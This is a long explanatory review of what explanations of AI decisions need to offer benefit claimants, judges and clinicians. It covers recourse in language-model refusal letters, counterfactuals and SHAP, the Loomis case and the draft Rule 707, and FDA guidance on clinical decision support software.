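In the simplest version, the formula starts at a neutral 0.5 and moves toward 1 or 0 depending on which side has the stronger arguments. Applied to the benefits case, suppose the only argument for stopping the payments is the unexplained deposits, with a strength of 0.8. The result is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. The household then adds the care-home invoices, with a strength of 0.9. There are two places to put them:

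- **Against stopping the payments:** the result is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.45, and the payments continue.
- **Against the argument about deposits:** that argument's strength drops to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. The result is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.54, which still narrowly favours stopping the payments.

The household could therefore win or lose with the same invoices, depending on where someone attached them. Everyone can see the arithmetic, but a claimant would need expert help to notice that the placement matters.

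Dejl and colleagues compared ArgEval's recommendations for nine treatments and 360 invented patients with the answers expected under rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The best version matched 88% of those answers, about the same as asking a language model directly. Every version of ArgEval generated less than half as much text as the language models did when asked directly, because it reused its general arguments from one patient to the next. But the quality of those arguments varied, and the worst version matched only 44% of the expected answers.

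The researchers then took a version that matched 80% and corrected two faults they had noticed in one patient's recommendations. They adjusted the strengths of the arguments about a high dose of radiation and clarified two descriptions so the system would recognise when a tumour in the thalamus made surgery unsuitable. The match across all patients rose to 88%.

That is an impressive result for two corrections, but a third of the invented patients had tumours in the thalamus, so the second correction was likely to help many of them. The researchers also already had the expected answers, and they didn't test whether clinicians or patients could find such faults.

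ArgEval's explanations are faithful in the sense that they show the arguments that produced the recommendation. They don't show why the language model gave an argument a strength of 0.8 instead of 0.6, a difference that could decide the case.

This improves on an ordinary appeal because a correction also applies to other people. If the office accepted the household's invoices as a general argument, the next family paying a care-home bill might never receive a letter. A persuasive but false argument would also affect other people, so the office would need someone with the authority to approve each change and answer for it.

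## When does an explanation tell people what to do next?

A household with no grounds for a challenge may just want to know what to change before applying again. An explanation can be true and cite the right rule without helping the household work that out.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes an invented family applying for public housing in the United States. Federal rules bar families that have net assets over $100,000 or own a home suitable to live in, and this family is barred on both grounds. Gemma-4-12B, a small language model from Google, received the rules and the application and correctly wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit. But if the family brings its assets under $100,000 and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

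### One fact from every reason

Arunkumar V calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, without the person having to ask for something different. (Telling a student to apply for another grant doesn't count.)

Here a "reason" is a set of facts that is enough for a refusal, but would not be if any fact were left out. There are two reasons to refuse the family, its assets and its home. The family has to remove both to be accepted, so a useful explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from each. If it cites only the assets, the family could change them and still be refused because of its home. Mathematicians call a selection that includes at least one fact from every reason a hitting set.

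An explanation that gives only one reason can be enough if the reasons overlap. Suppose a grant scheme refuses full-time students who either have no job or live with their parents. A student in both situations could remove both reasons by switching to part-time study. An explanation that cites only full-time study and the lack of a job therefore passes the test. But if the student finds a job instead, the scheme will refuse them again because they still study full-time and live with their parents.

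The test is generous because an explanation passes if any change to the cited facts would work, even a change not mentioned in the explanation. A letter could pass by citing every fact in the file, so Arunkumar V also measured what share of the cited facts belonged to a real reason.

The paper acknowledges that its mathematics isn't new. An agency can use it to work out from its rules alone, before anyone writes a letter, which refusals a one-reason letter can't help with.

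### Twenty models and 420 refusals

Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into programs that give an exact answer for every combination of facts. Three sets cover US food assistance, public housing and federal student aid, and four control access to documents or software. In six of the seven sets, addressing just one reason would not reverse the decision in at least 95% of the possible refusals with two or more reasons. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact, and addressing any one of them was enough to reverse the refusal.

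These percentages are of combinations of facts, not of real applicants, who may be much less likely to fail several tests at once. But benefit rules often work like this, because any one disqualifying condition is enough to rule an applicant out.

The benchmark has 420 refusals, 60 from each of seven systems. For each system, half the refusals have a single reason and half have several. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of these refusals under various instructions, and another language model listed the facts cited in each explanation. The author labelled 200 explanations by hand, and for 95% of them the labels gave the same verdict on recourse as the model's lists.

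The main finding is that, for the small models, checking whether an explanation gives a true reason for the refusal helped identify explanations that give recourse when the refusal had one reason, but not when it had several. The check's score is how often it rates an explanation that gives recourse above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.93 for refusals with one reason and 0.49 for those with several. Across all 20 models, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one complete, correct reason for a multi-reason refusal would have left the person refused even if they had acted on it.

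Asking another language model to judge correctness didn't help much. Three models gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, and their ratings scored 0.56 to 0.62. When they rated whether acting on the explanation would work, the best model scored 0.97 and the weakest 0.67. An office that reviews its letters should ask directly whether acting on them would work. Checking a letter against the statute is a separate test, which the housing letter would presumably pass.

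More capable models did better. Five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave recourse in 92% to 99% of multi-reason refusals, compared with 23% to 70% for the 11 small open models, which anyone can download. Reasoning before answering also made a large difference. It raised four open models from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%. But every group did worse as the reasons multiplied:

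| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Only 34 of the refusals had four or more reasons, so the bottom row is the least certain. It also matters most to people with complicated lives, who are likely to fail several tests at once.

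### Asking for every rule

The simplest fix is to add a sentence to the instructions asking the model to name every rule that caused the refusal. This improved all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking three small models to tell the person exactly what to change made almost no difference. A model that identifies only one reason for the refusal will give advice about only that reason.

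An agency that runs the rules as software can do better by computing the reasons and putting them in the prompt. When given every reason, the same three models averaged 95%. At a minimum, the model needs the rules. Without them, Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model in the benchmark, fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. A benefits office risks this kind of failure if it asks a language model to write its letters from only the case file and the result.

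Complete explanations can conflict with advice to keep letters short. Official guidance on US credit notices says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. But if five independent reasons apply and the notice names four, an applicant who fixes only those four will be refused again. Naming every reason also reveals more about the rules, which could help someone trying to break into a computer system. For benefits, Arunkumar V on balance favours disclosure, and thinks a letter should name every reason or at least mention that there are others.

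Sometimes a letter can't help an applicant because the refusal rests partly on something they can't change, such as immigration status. This was true of between 45% and 86% of the possible multi-reason refusals in the three benefit programmes. The study didn't measure whether models tell applicants this.

### What happens when someone follows the advice?

Three small models were asked exactly what the person should change. To test their advice as written, Arunkumar V used a language model to extract the specific changes each explanation proposed, then reran the rules with those changes. More than 80% of the explanations proposed something usable, but it worked only 17% to 21% of the time. Even when an explanation had recourse validity, its advice worked in only about 60% of cases.

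In another test, 13 models, including two commercial ones, explained refusals to the applicant. Following their advice worked for 8% to 56% of explanations, depending on the model. Those figures may be a little low, because the models were asked why the request had failed, not what to do about it, and nobody checked by hand the changes extracted from the explanations. But applicants often get letters written to similar instructions, and they will look for advice in them anyway.

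### From recourse to causes

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) limits recourse to inputs a person can change, such as income but not age. Its software works on linear models, which add up weighted facts. It searches for the easiest changes that would reverse a refusal and lists them in a "flipset", for example going from five credit cards to three. The list could help loan officers who want to tell customers what to change.

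The software can also prove that no such change exists. In one credit dataset, some people had no recourse because the model used whether they had ever defaulted on a loan. Ustun and colleagues suggested asking about recent defaults instead, so that an old default would eventually stop counting against people. Only the developer can change what the model uses, so an explanation addressed to the applicant would never bring about this fix.

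Flipsets treat each fact as if a person could change it without affecting the others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, showed why this can produce bad advice. In their example, a lender approves a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance comes to $225,000. An applicant with a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in the bank reaches only $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if the applicant saves 30% of any extra salary, a raise of $10,000 is enough, rather than $25,000, because it also adds $3,000 to the balance and brings the total to $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

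The opposite mistake is also possible. Moving a rice paddy uphill lowers its temperature, so a move that seems helpful may not improve the harvest. The housing family could have a similar problem if it sold its home, because the proceeds would count towards its assets. Arunkumar V's test wouldn't detect this because it lets each fact change separately.

Karimi and colleagues therefore wanted to recommend actions instead of target values, and to account for the knock-on effects of those actions. This requires knowing how the facts about an applicant affect one another, and lenders mostly don't know that. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) points out that knowing the average effect isn't enough, because advice has to work for one particular person. A raise may increase most people's savings but not those of someone who sends the money to a relative.

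Lenders commonly use SHAP or LIME to pick the "principal reasons" in their letters. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested how often such letters name anything useful. With a simple model trained on home-equity credit data, 41% of refused applicants could have won approval by changing one fact, 37% needed to change several, and 22% could do nothing. Each explanation listed up to four facts, but in 77% of the SHAP explanations and 93% of the LIME ones, changing just one of those facts could not have won approval.

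No method could have brought that failure rate below 59%, because only 41% of applicants had a single change that worked. SHAP still missed nearly half of the cases where it could have helped. An important fact may be impossible to change, or may have to change in a strange direction. In another dataset, an applicant earning $4,100 a month would have had to earn at least $581 less for a change in income to lead to approval.

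### Are counterfactuals the best advice?

Most recourse research assumes that people should get a counterfactual. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested this assumption with participants who played career counsellors. They chose courses for students who had been turned down for an internship, aiming to get each student accepted as soon as possible. Some explanations were counterfactuals, which gave a set of skill ratings good enough for acceptance. Others were "reason codes", which ranked the three most important skills.

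In the main experiment, with 100 participants, the success rates were almost identical, at 78.5% for counterfactuals and 77.2% for reason codes, but speed differed. The software that generated the explanations didn't account for the course timetable, and in some tasks the courses it recommended took three semesters when a two-semester route existed. In those tasks, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.47 with reason codes. Most people followed the counterfactual closely even though it was slow. Yet 74% of participants preferred counterfactuals.

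A later experiment gave students two counterfactuals at once. More students succeeded, but students with reason codes were still faster when the timetable clashed with the advice.

This is good evidence that people need to be able to use what they know about their own lives. But reason codes had an advantage here, because the acceptance rule added up four skills, and strength in one could make up for weakness in another. In the housing case, no reduction in assets makes up for owning a home, and a ranked list could lead the family to fix only the first item.

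### What the officer can do

Upadhyay and colleagues stress that recourse is for the person a decision is about, not for the worker who makes it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers who call an explanation actionable should specify who can act on it and what decision it supports. The household can correct a fact, reapply or appeal. The officer can't, but she can verify a fact, ask for a document, override the flag, refer the case to someone else, or defend her decision.

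In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers using mock AI recommendations about drug doses or class placements. They catalogued 60 actions and 12 kinds of information that supported them. Participants most often wanted information from trusted sources outside the model, such as clinical guidelines and state teaching standards. Doctors also wanted to know whether colleagues had rejected the recommendation, and one expected a reply to a medical query within 20 minutes.

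Most of the "actions" in the catalogue were mental, such as trusting the system more. Mansi and colleagues reasonably argue that people often need to understand something before they can act on it. But an officer who only feels more confident about a flag has nothing new to present at a hearing, and her confidence may come from automation bias.

The counterfactual about the late report shows how differently the two lists can turn out. Suppose the only explanation is that the household's claim would have scored 0.64 if its income report had arrived on time:

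| Who could act | Action | Does the explanation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Household | Correct a fact | Only if the office recorded the date wrongly |
| Household | Reapply | Yes, by filing on time |
| Household | Appeal | Hardly, because the report really was late |
| Officer | Verify a fact | Yes, but only the filing date |
| Officer | Ask for a document | No, because it doesn't mention the deposits |
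| Officer | Override the flag | No, because it gives no evidence that the claim is honest |
| Officer | Refer the case | No, because it gives no sign that the model is unreliable here |
| Officer | Defend the decision | No, because a late form doesn't prove undeclared income |

An explanation can also help the officer without helping the household. If equally accurate models disagree about a claim, for instance, she has a reason to refer it or ask for bank statements, but the household can't do anything about the disagreement before next month.

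A short explanation could help both the officer and the household if it stated that the deposits raised the score most, that the model has no information about where the money comes from or goes, and that bank statements and invoices might settle the matter. They would then know which documents to request or send. The household might also ask the sister to pay the care home directly. If its deposits then matched its declared income, the score would fall to 0.30 without anyone hiding anything.

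### Scores without written rules

The exact results about public housing depend on having the complete rules in a form a computer can run, and even then Arunkumar V had to simplify them, for example by modelling food assistance only for people who live alone. A learned fraud score has no such list of rules, so in general nobody can list every reason for a flag and promise that removing those reasons will clear it.

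Some learned models are simple enough to check anyway. On the scorecard described earlier, the household has exactly the 6 points needed for a flag, so removing any of the three facts that added points would clear it. With an opaque model, Cheon and colleagues can still determine exactly whether changing a single fact would change the result, if that fact takes a limited number of values and the developer lets them run the model on each. For quantities such as income, they test a sample of values, which could miss a narrow range that would change the result. Approximating a complicated model with a linear one may find useful changes, but as Ustun and colleagues note, it can't prove that none exist.

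All of these methods also assume that the model stays the same. If the developer retrains the fraud model before next month, the household could file on time and still get flagged. Even if the model stays the same and the score falls to 0.64, the officer may come across the £600 in a routine review and ask about it, so the office shouldn't word its advice about the score as a promise about the payments.

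## What do judges need from an AI explanation?

Judges need different explanations for different tasks. If the household appeals, a judge will review a decision that an officer made with the help of AI, and will have to decide how to interpret the 0.82. Other judges use AI tools themselves, for instance when they read a risk score before sentencing someone. Trial judges also decide whether a jury may hear about an AI system's output.

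| What the judge is doing | What someone has to explain |
|---|---|
| Using a risk score or an AI-written draft | What the tool measures or relies on, where it tends to go wrong, and how far it influenced the judge |
| Admitting AI output as evidence | Why the method is reliable and suits the facts of this case |
| Reviewing an AI-assisted decision | What the official relied on, and how to check it |

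### Loomis and the secret score

In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the risk tool that Rudin and ProPublica disagreed about. He scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and gave him six years in prison and five of supervision.

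Loomis argued that this violated due process, partly because the developer treated the weights as a trade secret and he couldn't check whether the scores were accurate. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that he could check the questionnaire answers and public records that went into the scores, even though he couldn't see how the software combined them.

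The court did rule that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, including that the developer won't disclose the weights, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about how it treats minority offenders.

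The court required a justification for the sentence and general cautions about the tool, but no explanation of Loomis's scores. The cautions are accurate, but it's hard to see how a judge should use them. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate minority offenders' risk still doesn't know whether it overrated this defendant's, or by how much. And almost any judge can find other factors that support a sentence, whether or not the score was decisive. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted sentencing judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that her own court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a problem in the case.

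### How judges use risk scores

Judges don't always follow risk scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied Virginia, where judges receive scores for some people convicted of non-violent felonies. It found that high scorers got longer sentences than before and low scorers got shorter ones, but it found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The disappointing result was partly due to age. Young people score high because they reoffend more often, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency.

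In a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, the court received a pretrial risk assessment in some cases and not in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the assessment made little overall difference to the decisions.

The Virginia result suggests that judges would benefit from knowing how much a defendant's age contributes to his risk score. If a 19-year-old with a single conviction scores as high-risk mostly because he is 19, the judge should know that, because the law may treat his age as a reason for a lighter sentence. A single number combines the effects of his age and his record. A readable scorecard or a decent feature attribution would separate them.

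### The parole experiment

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested whether warning people about an AI system's bias makes their own decisions fairer. They recruited 48 people in the United States with no particular expertise, split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. For each of a series of candidates, participants decided whether to grant parole and predicted whether the candidate would reoffend within two years.

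The profiles came from the COMPAS data for Broward County. The researchers added photographs and copied each criminal history across Black and white, male and female candidates, so that no group had a worse record than another. Half the candidates had gone on to reoffend.

Every participant worked under three conditions, in varying order. They made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation to grant or deny parole, and 32 with a recommendation plus a chart. The chart showed the size and direction of the AI's supposed ethnic bias and how much each feature contributed to it. There was no actual AI. The recommendations were right half the time by design, and a random number generator produced the charts.

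In the table, a gap is the difference between a participant's results for two groups, in percentage points, whichever group did better.

| Average result | Alone (8 decisions) | With AI (16) | With AI and bias chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Share of parole denials that were correct | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy gap by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
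| Accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap in denial rates by race | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Gap in wrongful denials by race | 39.6 | 19.8 | 17.0 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Overall accuracy didn't change. The gaps on seven of the ten fairness measures shrank significantly across the conditions and were smallest with the chart. Participants agreed with the AI slightly less often when they had the chart (57% of the time, against 59%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. They also found the chart harder to use. They correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60%.

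Daish and colleagues conclude that fairness explanations made people fairer, but this is doubtful because the accuracy gaps they compare come from different numbers of decisions. An unbiased person who is right about 60% of candidates of either race might judge four Black and four white candidates and get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. On average, luck alone would produce a gap of about 27 points with eight decisions, 19 with 16, and 14 with 32. The reported gaps by race were 27, 17 and 11, respectively.

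Because the researchers counted gaps in either direction as bias, these chance differences don't cancel out. They ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect from the unequal numbers, but the results are so close to the chance figures that the concern remains. Comparing eight decisions from each condition would be a fairer test.

The improvement in parole denials is also odd. Half the candidates reoffended, so anyone who denied parole at least once and was right more than half the time overall must have been right about most of the people they denied. An average of 45% for denials may therefore reflect how the researchers scored participants who denied few people or none.

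Even a clear result would tell us little about judges. The participants had no legal training, heard no arguments, and would never have to defend a decision to an appeal court. In much of the United States, a parole board rather than a judge would make this decision. The recommendations contained no useful information, so the experiment couldn't show whether a bias warning leads people to reject good advice. The charts described a model's overall bias, which is closer to the *Loomis* warnings than to an explanation of one person's score.

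### Language models in chambers

A draft judgment raises a different problem, because the judge may adopt the reasons in it. In 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that their staff had written with help from AI. The orders contained errors, and one named parties who weren't in the case. Both judges told the Senate that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

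When AI drafts a document, the judge needs the source of each factual and legal statement so that someone can look it up. The model's account of why it wrote a particular sentence matters much less. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026) describes a legal-technology conference where three judges discussed how chambers use these tools and which responsibilities no judge should delegate.

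Checking the citations won't show whether the draft led the judge to the result. A language model can write a competent judgment for either side, so a judge who asks only for a draft refusing the appeal will get good reasons to refuse it. The judge could reach a provisional decision first, as the benefits officer could, and also ask for the opposite judgment to see whether it is just as convincing.

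### AI output as evidence

Rule 702 sets the test for expert evidence in American federal courts. The party offering the expert must show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. An expert who uses AI has to meet this test. The rule is less clear about AI output presented without an expert, for example by a witness who ran a face-recognition search but doesn't know how the software works.

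The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tried to fill this gap with a new Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025. It would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, but not to the output of simple scientific instruments. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its May 2026 agenda (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026)).

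Many objectors thought the rule was unnecessary. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered such evidence and that the need for the rule was speculative. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant (LexVisio, *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, 2026). In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one person reported searching the case law and finding no attempt to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence, the opposite of what the committee intended.

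According to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association took the other side, saying the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, but they disagreed about whether an expert should always have to vouch for the output.

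On 7 May 2026 the committee discussed a redraft but decided not to publish it, and it reported that decision to its parent committee for the meeting on 3 and 4 June. The redraft refers to "artificial intelligence" and keeps the four requirements. It adds that the party offering the evidence must give the other side reasonable notice and "ordinarily" provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, though other proof would be enough in exceptional circumstances.

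The draft note that accompanies the rule says courts should usually find a system's output unreliable if nobody can explain the system. An expert could overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The committee would therefore accept good test results in place of an account of how the system reached its answer.

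That is sensible if the tests resemble the case. Suppose a face-recognition program wrongly matches two strangers only once in 100,000 comparisons. If police search a million photographs, they should expect about ten false matches, even if none of the photographs shows the culprit. Someone has to tell the court both the program's error rate and how the police used it. The draft note therefore includes questions about whether developers validated the system in similar circumstances and whether the opposing party received enough information about how and why it works.

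The rule's future is doubtful. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for over three years. The committee planned to meet technology experts in October, partly to find out whether it needed a rule at all. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) describes the resulting session in Boston on 15 October. It opened with a panel on deepfakes, which are the subject of a separate draft rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

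For now, no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, as law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out in an abstract reproduced by Solum (2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). Bellin proposes a solution based on the hearsay rule, which generally excludes statements made outside court. The committee doubts that this rule fits, because the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine software. Ontario is also drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

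Rule 707 wouldn't have helped Loomis even in a federal court. Apart from the rules on privilege, the Federal Rules of Evidence don't apply to sentencing or bail, where judges mostly see risk scores. A prosecutor might therefore need an expert to present an AI's conclusion to a jury, but not to present a risk score to the sentencing judge.

### Should criminal courts demand more?

Porębski's *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary* sorts tools into readable models, opaque models with adequate post-hoc explanations, and opaque models without them. Porębski would keep the last group out of judicial decisions, because the parties and higher courts must be able to learn the reasons for a ruling. Porębski would also limit criminal courts to readable models, but would allow a lower standard in other branches of law.

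The argument rests on the different purposes of criminal and civil law. Criminal law can put people in prison and must protect them against the state, a much more powerful opponent. Civil courts mostly settle disputes over money, so speed matters more and mistakes usually do less harm. Poland already applies this distinction to online hearings, which it has allowed widely in civil cases since 2020 but restricts in criminal ones. Porębski adds that courts must resolve lasting doubts in favour of the accused. An approximate explanation leaves doubts about the tool, and those could undermine a conviction.

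This last point is weaker for risk scores because the principle about doubt mainly concerns guilt. Judges generally consult risk scores after conviction or at bail hearings, when guilt isn't the issue.

The branch of law is also a crude measure of what someone can lose. A small criminal fine does less damage than a civil order that evicts a family. Our household's case is neither a prosecution nor a private dispute, but it has the features that worry Porębski most, a powerful public body and a serious loss. Porębski deliberately writes in general terms and leaves room for different standards in different subfields. Setting the standard by the stakes and the imbalance of power would be simpler, and the benefits office would then need a readable model too.

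### Are judges any easier to explain?

People often reply to demands like these that human judges are opaque too. Górski's comparison of AI with judges raised the question of what lies behind a written judgment. A study of bail decisions offers rare evidence on that question.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,361 cases that 21 magistrates decided in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates released defendants on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, in 17.5% of cases and set money bail in the rest.

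For each magistrate, the researchers found every small decision tree that predicted that magistrate's decisions about as well as the best one. They picked out the cases that none of these trees got right, about 18% of the total. They read the paperwork for 100 of these cases, and in every one the trees lacked relevant information or the data was wrong. For example, someone had ticked two contradictory boxes, the magistrate knew about charges in another county, or one family assault was far more violent than another with the same legal label.

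After removing all the unexplained cases, the researchers fitted a new tree for each magistrate. The tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21. This result is less impressive because they had removed the decisions that small trees couldn't predict. Before the removal, the best tree reached 85% for only four magistrates, though those trees came from a different algorithm.

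The comparisons between magistrates are more troubling. In pairs of similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. For defendants aged 24 or under, the trees for two of the magistrates gave opposite results in 94% of cases. Whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most important variables for 12 of the 21 magistrates. Some of this may reflect details that came out at the hearing but are missing from the data, such as how violent an assault was.

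The study partly supports the claim that human reasons are no more transparent. No defendant could have learned from one magistrate's written reasons that the magistrate next door would probably have decided differently. The study needed thousands of cases to find that, just as the benefits office would need a large batch of claims to find the postcode effect.

But the written reasons showed the researchers what had happened in cases that the trees couldn't explain. The trees are post-hoc explanations of the magistrates' decisions, and they have the weaknesses that Rudin, one of the study's authors, has criticised in explanations of software. For one magistrate, 1,188 trees fitted about equally well, and they can't all describe how that person thinks. The researchers didn't check whether the reasons on the forms matched the factors in the trees, so we don't know how faithful the reasons were.

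Manchanda and colleagues' results weaken the argument that courts should tolerate opaque software because judges are opaque too. If a few lines of rules can predict many of a magistrate's decisions, a court that wants a tool could use one that everybody can read. The researchers don't want to replace judges with algorithms, however.

### What courts demand when they review a decision

A judge reviewing an official's decision can rely on the official's duty to give reasons, and can also ask whether the person affected could check the result. Houston's school district used a private company's software to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and sought to dismiss teachers with low scores. The company kept its methods secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' due-process claim to go to trial because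 they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The judge thought errors could come from the data or the code, and the district had acknowledged that correcting one teacher's score might change everyone else's.

It was enough for the Wisconsin court that Loomis could check the inputs. The Houston judge also wanted the calculation to be open to checking. In the judge's view, the company could keep its trade secrets, but the district might have to stop using the scores for such decisions.

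So far, courts have been most concerned with contestability. Notice, access to the inputs and a chance to verify the result all help the other side make an argument, without requiring a full account of the model. This focus on argument is also why some researchers think argumentation-based explanations suit courts.

Courts demand less **faithfulness** from software than one might expect. In *Loomis*, the court allowed the score to be used without any explanation of how it was calculated, and under the draft note to Rule 707, validation studies would be enough instead. Judges must be truthful about their own reasons, including how a score influenced them, but nobody can easily check whether they are.

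**Actionability** gets the least attention. For a judge, an explanation is actionable if it supports an order the judge can make, such as excluding the evidence, adjourning for an expert's report, or sending a decision back to the official. The *Loomis* warnings are only advice to be cautious. In the household's case, telling the tribunal that the model doesn't account for where money comes from would be enough, because the judge could then ask about it.

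## What do clinicians need from an AI explanation?

A doctor who doubts an AI recommendation may have to treat the patient that afternoon, whereas a judge who doubts a score can adjourn the hearing and ask for more evidence. The doctor can often order another test first. To decide whether to order one, and which, the doctor needs to know quickly whether the advice suits this patient and what would confirm or refute it. American law on medical software assumes that doctors can judge such advice if developers give them the right information.

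### Software that a doctor can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including a lot of software. In 2016, Congress exempted some programs that advise health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on this exemption, sets out four conditions, all of which a program must meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
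- It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The last condition gives developers a commercial reason to explain their software. Software that meets all four conditions is exempt from the device rules, so the doctor in effect reviews it instead of the agency.

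The FDA recommends four kinds of disclosure. One of its examples is a program that suggests follow-up options for people with chronic lung disease, based on their age and how much they walk.

| What the developer should disclose | In the lung-disease example |
|---|---|
| The purpose, the intended user and the intended patients | The program is for non-urgent decisions by trained professionals |
| The inputs and how to obtain them | Age, average daily steps, and how and when someone measured them |
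| How the developer built and tested the program, on what data, and with what results | A plain-language summary of the method and any validation studies |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including gaps in the data | A comparison with similar patients, and the number of days with no step count |

Much of the FDA's list concerns how well the program works and for whom. The FDA also says that doctors benefit from seeing how the program applied its logic to a patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline, but nothing on the list requires a SHAP chart. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may find other ways to satisfy the statute.

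The January 2026 version of the FDA's guidance relaxed some of the rules from 2022. Previously, an exempt program had to offer a list of options. Now the FDA won't enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, such as one antibiotic, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The law firm Covington points out that the guidance gives developers no criteria for deciding when only one option is appropriate, and doesn't directly address how AI products could meet the four conditions.

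The FDA will also tolerate some risk scores, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* by Cooley, another law firm. A program may estimate someone's risk of a cardiovascular event from their weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it becomes a regulated device, because the FDA thinks doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis of urgent advice. The new version also tells developers to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader, which should suit the experienced doctors who told Lee and colleagues that they wanted brief signals.

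The restriction on urgent advice makes sense, but the assumption that doctors with enough time and information will notice bad advice is doubtful. Cooley complains that the FDA cites only a 2004 aeronautics paper to support its concern about automation bias. More recent medical studies support the concern, but they also give reason to doubt that explanations are the remedy.

### Do explanations help doctors catch mistakes?

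Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), measured how far radiologists follow wrong suggestions. The experiment involved 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each image they saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the results:

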